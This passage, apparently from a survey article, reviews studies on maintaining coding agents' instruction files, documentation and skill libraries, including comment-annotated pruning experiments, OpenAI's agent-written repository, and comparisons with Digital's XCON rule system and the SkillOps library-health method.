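2. A program checks two of the hidden requirements and reports any failure in general terms, such as "the response's word count is off".
3. A new maintainer, with no memory of earlier rounds, adds or deletes instructions.

Some maintainers also had to attach a comment to each instruction. Here is an invented example:

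```
Write exactly four paragraphs.
# Round 6. Guess: four, because three and five both failed.
# Prompted by: a complaint about the number of paragraphs.
# Wrong if: the same complaint comes back.
```

The next maintainer reads the comments, but a program removes them before the executor sees the list. The benchmark's own instructions, 2.2 per task on average, show how long the list needs to be. Excess size is the percentage by which the maintainers' list exceeds that. These are the results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks:

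| Comments the maintainer could read | Instructions | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments unrelated to the task | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Earlier maintainers' comments on the same task | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Shorter runs help explain why the comments worked. Maintainers who wrote comments that nobody later read still got nearly half of the reduction in size, perhaps because they had to think about the evidence before adding a line. Maintainers who read comments from other tasks kept their lists just as short but met about five percentage points fewer requirements, apparently because they deleted lines they needed.

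The form of the comments mattered a great deal. When maintainers wrote free-form notes instead of filling in fixed fields, the excess was 83.6%, almost the same as the 84.1% without comments. A team that only asks people to explain their additions may therefore gain little. Hiding the comments from the executor also seemed to help. When the executor could read them, the lists ended up 28.5% too long and it performed no better.

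The tasks are very different from maintaining a real instruction file. The first and last rows of the table differ by only about four short instructions, and the requirements never changed, so no entry could become outdated. The maintainers also learned little. The executor met 22.2% of requirements with no instructions, 44.0% with the maintainers' instructions and 85.6% with the benchmark's own, so the maintainers achieved about a third of the possible improvement. Comments kept their lists short but didn't help them discover more of the requirements.

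### Stronger maintainers add more

In the main experiment, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 played both roles. Chakrabarti then tried stronger models as maintainers for 15 rounds. Without comments, the excess was 68% for Haiku, and comments reduced it by 71 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, the excess was 207% and comments reduced it by 189 points. For Claude Opus 5, it was 572% and comments reduced it by 351 points, while also raising the share of requirements met by about 8 points.

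Stronger models thus benefited more from comments, but comments only slowed the growth for Opus, which still ended up with about 221% more instructions than necessary.

The lists also grew much less in another test, where the hidden requirements were coding conventions. After six rounds without comments, they were only 1.7% longer than the reference. With comments, they were a third shorter than the reference, and the executor met about as many requirements (35.7%, against 34.4% without comments).

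### A small test on real repositories

Chakrabarti also took 11 real instruction files as they were just before a rewrite. The files gave few reasons for their instructions, so a language model read up to 256 earlier commits in each repository and wrote a comment for every instruction. A second model then pruned the files, with or without the comments. An executor used each version on 37 later tasks from the same repositories, and two other models judged how often it followed the instructions that the maintainers had kept in their own rewrite.

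| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Pruning with comments beat the maintainers' rewrite by 6.7 percentage points, which is the basis for the paper's headline improvement of 17.7%. It beat the untouched file by only 2.1 points, and Chakrabarti reports no significance test for that comparison. The executor also followed the surviving instructions more often with the long original than with the short rewrite, the opposite of what we would expect if long files make instructions harder to follow. The study covered 11 files and one round of pruning, so any of these differences could change in a larger study. The judges are another source of error, since in 25 cases where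 they disagreed, labels assigned by hand matched one judge 22 times and the other twice.

The method is still useful for existing files. If a model can reconstruct some of the helpful reasons from old commits, a team could start by having an agent draft the missing comments.

### Owners, reasons, review triggers and deletion conditions

Jarmak proposes that every instruction have an owner, a reason, a failure or outcome that it should affect, a review trigger and a deletion condition. The shop could write:

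```
- Wait two seconds before retrying a refund.
  # Owner: payments team
  # Reason: the provider rejected faster retries on 12 May
  # Should prevent: refunds that fail with "too many requests"
  # Review when: the provider announces a new version
  # Delete when: faster retries work in the provider's test system
```

Jarmak keeps one instruction file partly in this way, naming the type of incident each prohibition prevents, but reports no measured benefit. The closest thing to a test is Chakrabarti's experiment, in which each comment named a failure and a result that would prove the instruction wrong. Nobody has tested whether including an owner or a review trigger helps.

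An owner matters most when the file's author leaves. Shanto and colleagues found that the median file had only one contributor, so the reasons for its instructions may exist only in that person's memory. On average across four file formats, 18.8% of files had a section on ownership or contacts, and 26.6% had one on maintenance. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a designated owner approve changes to the most important sections, and that teams keep a log of changes so that people don't just keep adding to the file.

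*Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) argues that obsolete laws accumulate because elections reward politicians for passing new ones and no institution is responsible for finding those that no longer work. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office took on that task with Stanford researchers. They used an AI legal research tool to find candidates for removal, consulted on them, and drafted an ordinance of more than 350 pages that eliminated about a third of the city's reporting requirements. The consultation matters because such tools make mistakes. In a federal pilot, another AI tool misread legal text and wrongly reported that some rules went beyond the law.

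Five comments on every line would make the median file about 200 lines longer, and many lines, such as the command for running the tests, have an obvious purpose and don't need them. Comments are more worthwhile for workarounds and prohibitions, which can look pointless once people have forgotten the incident behind them. Where possible, the deletion condition should be checkable by a program, such as whether any file still imports MUI.

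These comments can go stale like any others, but a maintainer can still learn what to check from an outdated reason. Chakrabarti also advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-related instructions from automatic pruning. If a rule against deleting customer data has had no visible effect for a year, nobody can tell from that whether it prevented an accident.

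## OpenAI's agent-written code base: a short index, automatic checks and regular clean-up

An owner, a reason and a deletion condition help maintainers decide whether to keep an individual instruction. A team at OpenAI reorganised its whole knowledge store after its instruction file filled up with stale rules. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is an inside account of the project. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025, and Codex wrote all the code, tests and documentation, as well as the first AGENTS.md. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

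Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents and merged about 1,500 pull requests, or roughly ten a day. People did not have to review these changes, and agents gradually took over almost all reviewing. As at Infosys, human attention limited the pace of work.

### Why one large instruction file failed

The team first tried to put everything in one big AGENTS.md. Lopopolo gives four reasons why this failed:

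1. The file took up room in the context window that the agent needed for the task, the code and the relevant documents. Agents missed important constraints or worked towards the wrong ones.
2. When everything in the file was "important", agents could not tell what mattered, and imitated whatever patterns were nearby.
3. The file went stale. Agents could not tell which rules still held, and people stopped maintaining it.
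4. Programs could not easily check one long text for missing subjects, old passages, owners or broken links.

Lopopolo writes that such a file "rots instantly" but does not say how long the file was or how many of its rules were out of date. It could plausibly go out of date quickly, because at ten merged changes a day the team could alter as much code in a week as a slower team does in months.

### An index of about 100 lines

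The new AGENTS.md has roughly 100 lines and mostly tells the agent where to look. The knowledge itself is in a folder of documents, shown here in simplified form:

```
AGENTS.md            index, loaded in every session
ARCHITECTURE.md      map of the program's main parts
docs/
  design-docs/       design decisions and their verification status
  exec-plans/        active plans, completed plans, known debt
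  generated/         description of the database
  product-specs/     what the features should do
  references/        guides to outside tools
  QUALITY_SCORE.md   grades for each part of the program
```

If the invented online shop used this layout, an agent fixing a refund would find the refund specification through the index and open only that. For complex tasks, the OpenAI team keeps a plan with a log of decisions, so the repository preserves many of the reasons that most instruction files leave out. The team also moves decisions from chat threads and Google Docs into the repository, because Codex cannot access them anywhere else.

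With an index, agents read any given stale line in fewer sessions, but the line is still there. A document that agents rarely open can, like a runbook, stay wrong for months, so the team also needed a way to find stale documents before an agent relied on them.

### Automatic checks and a documentation agent

Linters and other automatic jobs check that the documents are up to date, link to each other and have the right structure. Lopopolo does not explain how these jobs determine that a document is up to date. A recurring "doc-gardening" agent also looks for documents that no longer match what the code does and opens pull requests to correct them. A program can find a broken link in milliseconds, but only a reader can notice an outdated cancellation period like the one in the shop's README.

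### Rules moved from text into code

"When documentation falls short, we promote the rule into code," Lopopolo writes. For example, the team divides each business area of the program into layers and limits which layers can depend on which. A linter, itself written by Codex, rejects code that breaks the limits. Other checks cover names, file sizes and the format of log messages, and their error messages tell the agent how to fix the problem. The shop could replace its line about whole cents with a check that prints this:

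```
src/billing/refund.py, line 12: `fee` is a decimal fraction.
Store money as whole cents. Use `to_cents()` in src/billing/money.py.
```

An agent sees the message only when it breaks the rule, so the rule takes up no room in other sessions. If the shop switches to decimal fractions, the check will reject the first change that uses them, and somebody will have to update the check. A sentence in an instruction file gives no such signal that it is out of date. But a check can go on enforcing a rule long after the reason for it has disappeared, and the advice in its error message can become outdated if somebody renames `to_cents()`.

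*Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* (2026) recommends treating every line in an instruction file as a sign of a problem in the code. If agents keep putting new files in the wrong folder, a team can add a line about it, then make the folders less confusing and delete the line.

### Background tasks instead of Fridays

Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, and later sessions copy them again, so the technical debt compounds. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up after the agents and could not keep up.

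They then wrote "golden principles" into the repository, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Background agents now regularly scan for code that departs from these principles, update the quality grades and open small pull requests. Most of these requests take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. Lopopolo compares technical debt to a high-interest loan and says it is nearly always better to pay it down continuously in small instalments.

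### What OpenAI's account leaves out

Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. However, no second team built the same product with one large instruction file, or without the clean-up, for comparison. The account gives no error rates, such as the share of documents that were stale before and after the reorganisation, or the share of the documentation agent's corrections that were right. The team made many changes at once, and newer models may explain some of the improvement. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well the design of an entirely agent-written program holds up over years.

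In *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the account published on Martin Fowler's website, Birgitta Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that OpenAI has a vested interest in persuading people that agents can maintain code. She also observes that the measures all concern the code's internal quality and that none checks whether the product does what it should. This is a little harsh, since Lopopolo describes agents that start the application, reproduce a bug and record a video of the fix, but he does not report how many bugs got through.

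Böckeler doubts that the approach would be worth the effort for many older programs. She compares applying it to them with running an automatic code checker on a program that has never had one and being overwhelmed by alerts. The OpenAI team had no such backlog because it started from scratch. It also had five months to build its tools, which she thinks took much more work than maintaining a few text files.

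### How often people accept an agent's documentation fixes

GitHub has published figures for agents that do similar work. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* lists the pull requests that several agents proposed in one of the company's own projects, and how many people merged:

| The agent's job | Proposed | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Update the documentation every day | 59 | 57 |
| Shorten wordy documentation | 103 | 88 |
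| Keep the glossary in line with the code | 10 | 10 |
| Try the instructions as a newcomer would | 21 | 9 |
| Maintain slide decks | 5 | 2 |
| Test the documentation site on different devices | 2 | 2 |

The project merged 168 of 200 proposals, or 84%. The newcomer agent did worse, partly because some of its suggestions were too ambitious to carry out immediately. The agent that shortens documents does work that people rarely do themselves, but GitHub does not report whether anyone later missed the text it removed.

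A merge is weaker evidence than an accuracy check because it shows only that somebody accepted the change. Reviewers at Infosys rated poor documents highly, and a developer can easily approve a plausible paragraph without comparing it with the code. These reviewers also belonged to the project that was trying out the agents. The figures also don't include the number of stale passages the agents missed. GitHub says that agent-written documentation still needs review by a person or another agent.

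### Two incidents and a drift warning

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a much smaller project with a similar structure. Its only developer, whose background is in chemistry, had Claude Code write a multiplayer simulation of 108,000 lines over 70 days of part-time work. The instructions and documents for the agent grew to about 26,000 lines, nearly one for every four lines of code. Claude Code loaded about 660 of those lines in every session and retrieved the rest as needed.

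At least twice, outdated documents led the agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the project had replaced the data fields for characters' statistics with calculated values, but a document about combat still described the old fields. The agent used those fields to work out damage. The code looked correct, and only testing later in the same session revealed the error.

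Vasilopoulos partly automated the search for such documents. A table records which source files each document describes. At the start of a session, a program reads the recent commits and adds a warning to the agent's context if somebody has changed those files without updating the document. In the shop's case, a change to `refund.py` would trigger a warning about the refund document even if every name in it still existed, so this method can catch errors that DOCER would miss. It can also give a false alarm when a change doesn't affect anything in the document, and a trivial edit to the document might well silence a justified warning. Vasilopoulos does not report how often either happens.

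Upkeep took one to two hours a week, including updating documents after code changes and a regular 30- to 45-minute review of all of them. To read even the 34 reference documents in that time, a person would have had to read more than 300 lines a minute, so either the review was a skim or the agent did most of the reading. The project had no comparison group, and two incidents from one developer are too few to establish how common such errors are.

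### An agent that checks its own store

In *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent maintains the store with little human help. It teaches itself to use the traffic simulator SUMO by setting itself tasks, then saves what it learns as skills (how to do something) and knowledge pages (how the simulator behaves). A second agent, the critic, independently checks the result of each task. In a task about shared bicycles, the first agent concluded three times that SUMO lacked a necessary feature, and each time the critic found that the task could be done. SimSkill then saved a page about what SUMO can do, instead of one recording a limitation that never existed.

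Once at least ten entries have changed, a maintenance step compares them with the rest of the store:

1. Merge entries only if they are genuine duplicates.
2. Repair names, file paths and settings that no longer match.
3. Remove entries that newer ones have fully replaced, and redirect any skills that depended on them.
4. Repair links between entries and update the index.
5. Record every change in a log, and leave doubtful cases for later.

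In about 80 hours, the store grew from 15 entries to 303. SimSkill completed 54 maintenance passes and revised skills 60 times and pages 201 times, although it made some of these revisions while saving new lessons. Reusing old skills also exposed errors. For example, when the agent needed an old map-downloading script for a later task, it found that the script failed for places with negative longitudes and fixed it.

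SimSkill's workflow consists of written instructions, and during development it often stopped before the critic had run, so unchecked lessons could enter the store. Liu and colleagues added reminders, and they suggest having a separate program confirm that each required step left a record.

They tested the complete system against plain Claude Code on 80 new tasks, using three language models. The number of tasks solved rose from 53 to 65 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 13 to 25 with Qwen3.7-Max, but fell by one with GLM-5.2. Further tests removed the skills, the pages or both, but never just the maintenance step, so its contribution is unknown. The simulator also presumably did not change during the five days of learning, which would have made the store easier to keep accurate.

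### Do instruction files help at all?

All this upkeep is worthwhile only if the files are useful. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether they are with four combinations of coding agent and model. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no instruction files, and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added one. Each agent did every task with no file and with a file generated by its setup command, and also did the 138 tasks with the developers' file. An agent succeeded at a task if its code passed all the tests.

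| File | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, popular projects | −0.5 points (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Generated, lesser-known projects | −2 points (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Developers' own, lesser-known projects | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) | +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. Developers' files may still have a small benefit, since a p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% range of roughly −1 to +6 points, and they did significantly better than generated files. (The article gives 19% as the maximum rise in cost for developers' files, but that figure matches the average for the four agents.)

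The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. But the code overviews in most of the files did not lead agents any sooner to the files they had to change.

The Decoder reported on an earlier version of this study, which found that generated files tended to lower success rates. The revised version no longer supports such a strong claim. *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* notes that, also in the earlier version, generated files improved success by 2.7% once the researchers had removed all other documentation. This suggests that a generated file mostly repeats what an agent can find for itself.

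Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from 10 projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 17%. They did not test whether the code was correct, but they looked through 50 results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt.

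Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied how open-source projects changed after adopting coding agents, compared with similar projects that had not adopted them. Their main analysis covers projects that had not previously used other AI coding tools. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 24% in projects without the files and by 14% in projects with them.

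These figures do not show that the files protected the code. Projects with files were more popular and more active, and probably had more careful developers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified the projects by their files in November 2025, so some projects may have added the files after adopting agents. The gap could also be due to chance. If the two complexity estimates are independent, their published standard errors imply that the difference is only about 1.3 times its own standard error. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

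### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different outcomes, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A file can save an agent time on a small change without making it more likely to solve a hard problem. Lulla and colleagues also chose only files that described the project, its structure and its conventions, and limited the tasks to changes of 100 lines or fewer.

The results on efficiency are harder to reconcile. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used, and found that developers' files raised its average cost from $0.38 to $0.54 per task. That estimate is imprecise, and cost is not the same as time, but the two studies' results point in opposite directions. Differences in projects and tasks may explain this more than the difference in models.

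Passing tests also measures only part of what instruction files are for. If the shop's file leads an agent to store money as whole cents, the code may pass the same tests as code that uses decimal fractions, and the file will seem to have had no effect. An average can also hide opposite effects. Mohammadi and colleagues found that a correct document about conventions greatly improved agents' choices and an outdated one made them worse, so a file with both correct and outdated lines might have little effect overall.

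The evidence for a short index still comes mostly from OpenAI's experience. OpenAI's index leads to specifications and design decisions, which an agent could not reconstruct by searching the code, so the finding that overviews do not help agents find code does not clearly count against it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared loading the whole AGENTS.md with giving the agent a hint about pages it could open when needed. The second method is close to OpenAI's, but the pages covered more than the AGENTS.md in all except one of the projects, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the layout from that of the extra content.

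## Stored procedures that a machine executes: Digital's XCON and agents' skill libraries

An agent that opens a stale document may notice the problem and work around it, but a program that executes procedures exactly as written cannot. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, kept thousands of such procedures, written as rules, in XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble the computers customers had ordered. XCON kept working well, but its rules became harder to change. Agents' skill libraries also contain procedures that a machine executes, and some researchers are trying to maintain these libraries before they too become hard to change.

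### How XCON used its rules

An order for a Digital computer was a long list of parts, such as processors, memory, disk drives and cabinets. Orders often left something out or combined parts that did not work together. Technical editors used to check them by hand, which caused a bottleneck. XCON, first delivered in 1980, added or replaced parts where necessary and drew diagrams of how to fit everything together. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, undated lecture notes from Middlesex University, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was saving Digital about $25 million a year.

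XCON's knowledge was mostly in the form of if-then rules. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, gives an example, simplified here:

```
If    the current subtask is assigning power supplies,
      a module of a certain type is in a cabinet,
      the cabinet has room for a power supply,
      no power supply is available yet,
      and the voltage and frequency are known,
then  add a matching power supply to the order.
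```

XCON compared its rules with the current state of the order. If several rules matched, a built-in procedure chose one and XCON carried out its action. This changed the order, so different rules might match next time. Rules also controlled the switch from one subtask to the next. The sequence of steps therefore depended on the conditions of many separate rules, and a developer could not look it up in one place.

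### Rules that interfere with each other

Here are two invented rules for a cabinet with one free space:

```
Rule 1  If the cabinet has a free space and a memory module has no place,
        put the module in the space.
Rule 2  If the cabinet has a free space and no power supply,
        put a power supply in the space.
```

Each rule looks sensible, but if XCON uses rule 1 first, memory takes the last space and the computer has no power. A developer can prevent this by adding the condition "and the cabinet has a power supply" to rule 1, so that rule 2 runs first. Later, Digital introduces a cabinet that gets its power from the one next to it, and another developer exempts such cabinets from rule 2. Rule 1 now never matches them, so they ship without memory. A developer who investigates the fault will find a condition about power in a rule about memory, but no explanation of why it is there.

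XCON started with about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or twelve every working day. Much of this work was unavoidable because the rules described Digital's products, and Digital estimated that 40% to 50% of this product knowledge changed each year (Wright, 1993). Wright considers the upkeep the most serious drawback of XCON's approach.

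Soloway and colleagues judged XCON's performance satisfactory but found that it was getting harder to change. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls the maintenance problem "a nightmare". Neumann summarises why XCON was hard to change. Over the years, developers had used various tricks to force rules into the right order, like the extra condition in rule 1. Some rules also covered more than one situation, and a developer changing one could not be sure what it was originally for. Forgotten reasons mostly leave instruction files with lines that nobody deletes, but XCON's developers had to keep editing the rules whose reasons they had forgotten.

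### RIME, and what came after it

Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. As Neumann describes it, RIME let developers group the rules for each subtask and choose a method for carrying it out. A common method had four steps, illustrated here with power supplies:

1. Propose the power supplies that could go in the cabinet.
2. Eliminate those with the wrong voltage.
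3. Install one of the remaining power supplies.
4. Check whether the cabinet has enough power, then repeat or finish.

With this method, RIME supplied the rules that put the steps in order, so developers no longer had to add unrelated conditions to a rule just to delay it. RIME also had templates for the permitted kinds of rules, which kept developers from each inventing their own style.

RIME could make rules easier to change, but Digital would have to change them no less often because its products would keep changing. If RIME saved one hour per changed rule, Digital would still gain 3,100 hours a year, nearly two engineers' working time.

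Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while Digital was still writing it, so they could judge its potential but not how it held up over years of changes. Neumann calls RIME a partial remedy and argues that rules are poorly suited to controlling the order of steps in such a large system. Digital continued to work on configuration, and members of its team looked back on a decade of designing and building such systems in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989).

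Other designers tried to separate facts about products from the procedure for using them. Neumann proposed a hierarchy of parts with a separate description of the problem-solving strategy, and AT&T later built a configuration program around descriptions of its products instead of XCON-style rules. In such a system, a developer can add a new cabinet by describing it once, without editing every rule that mentions cabinets.

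### From rules to skills

Like an XCON rule, a skill specifies when to use it, in its description, and what to do, in its steps. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes an "activation condition" in its formal definition of a skill. But an agent can adapt the steps if something looks wrong, so a skill library tolerates errors better than XCON, unless the agent runs a script without reading it.

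Skills can still interfere with each other. If somebody adds a skill called `refund-customer` to the invented shop's library, the agent may start using it for tasks it used to do with `issue-refund`, even though nobody has changed `issue-refund`. In a large library, a search program may show the agent only the five skills that best match the task. If four of those are copies of the same skill, they may take the place of the one the agent needs.

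Many systems check a skill before storing it. According to the survey by Badhe and colleagues, Voyager tests each new skill, AutoSkill has a language model judge it, and Skill0 does neither. A test can show that `refund-customer` works, but unless the system also compares the new skill with those already stored, the library will end up with two skills that do the same job.

### A contract for each skill

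*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea of technical debt, which it takes from Cunningham and from Sculley and colleagues, to skill libraries. It focuses on defects that may not break any single skill but make the library worse for later tasks. Its program checks and repairs the whole library between tasks, then passes the cleaned version to an agent, which can use it without being modified.

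SkillOps gives every skill a contract with five parts. This is how the shop's refund skill might look:

| Part | Content for `issue-refund` |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The customer has paid, and the payment number is known |
| Operation | Run `scripts/refund.py` with the payment number |
| Output | The refunded amount in whole cents |
| Validator | Check that the order's status is "refunded" |
| Known failures | The payment provider rejects a second attempt within two seconds |

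XCON's rules already had preconditions and operations. The contract's other parts make it easier to see whether a skill worked and which skills can use its output. But the contract has no place to record why somebody added the skill, so its purpose could still be forgotten.

SkillOps uses the contracts to map how the skills in the library relate. It links two skills if one needs the other's output, and records whether that output has the right form. It treats two skills as duplicates if their preconditions and outputs are equivalent, and as alternatives if they reach the same goal by different operations. When SkillOps also plans the task, it uses these links to decide which skill can follow which, so nobody has to write the order into the preconditions by hand.

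### Calculating a library's health

Song and colleagues score each skill on five measures, all between 0 and 1:

- Utility (U) is the share of recent tasks that used the skill successfully.
- Redundancy (R) increases with the number of duplicates.
- Compatibility (C) is the share of the skill's links in which the output has the form that the next skill expects.
- Failure risk (F) is the share of the skill's runs that failed.
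- Validation gap (G) is 1 if the skill has no validator and 0 if it has one.

The measures have equal weight. With weights of one fifth, the scores also range from 0 to 1:

```
health of a skill   = (U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)) / 5
health of a library = average health of its skills
```

Say the shop's library contains `issue-refund`, its duplicate `refund-customer`, and `email-receipt`, which emails the customer the refund amount. The email skill takes an amount such as 12.50, but both refund skills output whole cents. The agent usually converts the amount itself, but sometimes tells a customer to expect 1250. In this example, redundancy is the share of the other skills that are duplicates.

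| Skill | U | R | C | F | G | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issue-refund` | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.61 |
| `refund-customer` | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.21 |
| `email-receipt` | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.44 |

The library's health is the average, 0.42. A large enough change in this score triggers a maintenance pass, but the individual measures determine what happens in it. With invented thresholds of 0.4 for redundancy and failure risk and 0.1 for utility, the pass would go like this:

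| Action | When SkillOps takes it | Result in the shop's library |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Two skills are duplicates and redundancy is high | Keep `issue-refund`, which has the higher utility, and drop `refund-customer` |
| Repair | Failure risk is high | None, because the merge has already removed `refund-customer` |
| Retire | Utility is low and a duplicate exists | None, for the same reason |
| Add validator | The skill has no validator | `email-receipt` gets a check that the emailed amount equals the refund |
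| Add adapter | A skill needs another's output in a different form | A small program converts cents into an amount such as 12.50 |

If the remaining skills' utility and failure risk stay the same, the library's health rises to 0.875. Neither skill has run again yet, so the higher score does not show that customers will get more correct emails.

The utility measure also gives low scores to skills for rare emergencies. A procedure for restoring the orders database might be vital once a year but still score close to zero. SkillOps would keep it, because the algorithm retires only skills that have a duplicate, but it would also keep an obsolete skill if there was only one copy. It would presumably have kept Knight Capital's Power Peg function, which went unused for nine years and then caused enormous losses.

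A skill can also be at risk because of the skills that supply its input. Song and colleagues therefore add part of the highest risk among those suppliers to each skill's own:

```
new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest supplier risk
```

If α is 0.5, a skill with a risk of 0.1 that depends on one with a risk of 0.7 gets a new risk of 0.4. SkillOps might then add a validator before the skill fails. In the tests this raised success by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about one more task in 185, but Song and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that it does not improve success.

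### What the tested program can repair

The program in the tests relies mostly on simple rules. It picks out skills to merge only if their text is identical, which it checks by comparing a short code computed from each. It would miss the shop's two refund skills if their wording differed at all. Merging near-duplicates can lose a condition that matters, as with Xerox's repair tips, and this method largely avoids that risk, but it leaves many duplicates in the library.

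To repair a skill with missing files, the program copies them from a duplicate that still has them. It finds missing validators in much the same way. This suits the experiment because the researchers made the damaged skills by copying good ones and removing or altering parts. In a real library, a broken skill may well have no duplicate to copy from.

A clean-up pass over 2,000 skills took less than a second on an ordinary processor, and the few calls to a language model cost less than a cent.

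### Tests on household tasks

Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on 185 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-only benchmark of household chores. A typical task takes seven steps, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. The skills came from SkillsBench, a separate collection of 229 skill files in 58 categories, and it is unclear how many relate to chores. The methods that need a language model used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

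A plan counted as a success only if its steps exactly matched the benchmark's own sequence, so a different order could fail even if it would have worked in the simulated house. A plan could also pass without being carried out there. The test therefore measures planning more than whether the stored procedures work.

With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps did better than every other method:

| Method | Success rate |
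|---|---|
| ReAct, which gets the whole library in its prompt | 12.8% |
| SkillWeaver, which repairs skills during a task | 50.3% |
| Search by keywords and text similarity | 58.2% |
| Search that follows dependencies between skills | 61.1% |
| A language model that ranks the skills and makes a plan | 70.6% |
| SkillOps | 79.5% |

SkillOps leads the language-model planner by 8.8 points in the paper's summary and 8.9 in its results. Part of this lead may come from better information, because SkillOps received important details of each task in a structured form. Song and colleagues say that the other methods did too, but in a separate comparison the planner scored 70.8% without these details, almost the same as in the main test. With them it scored 79.5%, the same as SkillOps. When neither had the details, SkillOps led by 6.5 points.

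SkillOps also includes its own planner, so the 79.5% success rate does not reflect maintenance alone. Success fell to 71.9% without library maintenance, a drop of about eight points, and to 15.7% without the planner. Removing only the merges also reduced success to 71.9%, which suggests that duplicates caused much of the harm.

The other actions' contributions are harder to judge. Without adapters, success fell to 13.2%, far below the result with no library maintenance, probably because SkillOps also inserts adapters while planning a task and the researchers switched off both uses.

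### From 200 skills to 2,000

In another test, Song and colleagues enlarged the library to 2,000 skills while increasing the share of damaged ones. SkillOps stayed at about 80%, and the keyword and similarity search fell from 43.4% to 35.9%. The language-model planner fell only from 51.0% to 49.4%, so SkillOps led it by about 30 points throughout.

In this test, the other methods did not get the structured task details. In a separate set of runs where they did, the planner's success rose from 70.6% with 200 skills to 80.4% with 2,000, and SkillOps finished only 3.4 points ahead. More skills did not necessarily make an agent worse, even when many were damaged copies.

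The large libraries contained at most 229 distinct skills, the originals, and the rest were copies or damaged versions. (The damaged share rose from 15% to 90% according to the main text, but from 0% to 50% according to a table in the appendix.) Maintenance reduced the largest library from 2,000 skills to 749, mostly through merges, so at least 520 unnecessary versions remained. A company's library of 2,000 skills would probably contain far more distinct procedures, fewer exact copies and more skills that partly overlap.

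### Cleaning the library for other agents

The better test of maintenance is to give the same agent the library before and after cleaning. Song and colleagues did this with seven agents and 200 skills:

| Agent | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and similarity search | 38.2% | 41.1% | +2.90 |
| SkillWeaver | 41.3% | 43.8% | +2.46 |
| Similarity search | 32.3% | 33.4% | +1.12 |
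| Keyword search | 41.8% | 42.8% | +1.00 |
| Dependency search | 42.8% | 43.6% | +0.80 |
| Language-model planner | 49.8% | 50.3% | +0.50 |
| ReAct | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0 |

The paper's summary reports gains of 0.68 to 2.90 points for agents that rely on search, though the smallest such gain in this table is 0.80. These gains are small. Each agent did the 185 tasks with three different libraries, so one point is between five and six successes in 555 runs, and 2.90 points is 16.

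Maintenance did not help ReAct and only slightly helped the language-model planner, which can reject unsuitable skills while planning. SkillWeaver, the only agent in the table that repairs its own skills, had the second-largest gain. Song and colleagues also conclude that maintenance may conflict with such agents, but the only evidence is small increases in the amount of text SkillWeaver processed at some library sizes.

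Showing the agent more search results may help as much as cleaning the library. In a separate test with 200 skills, increasing the number of results from 6 to 24 raised the success rate of keyword and similarity search from 43.4% to 48.1%. With 1,000 skills, it rose from 34.6% to 44.3%. More results take up more of the context window, but nobody has to decide which skills to delete.

A current model would probably be better than GPT-4o-mini at ignoring a bad skill, so it might benefit less from a clean library. But it still couldn't choose a skill missing from the search results, and duplicates would still take up places in them. A more informative experiment would take a library that a team had used for a year, clean one copy, and give the same agent the team's next few hundred tasks with each version. The tasks should include some rare ones, since those are most likely to need a skill that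 looked useless.
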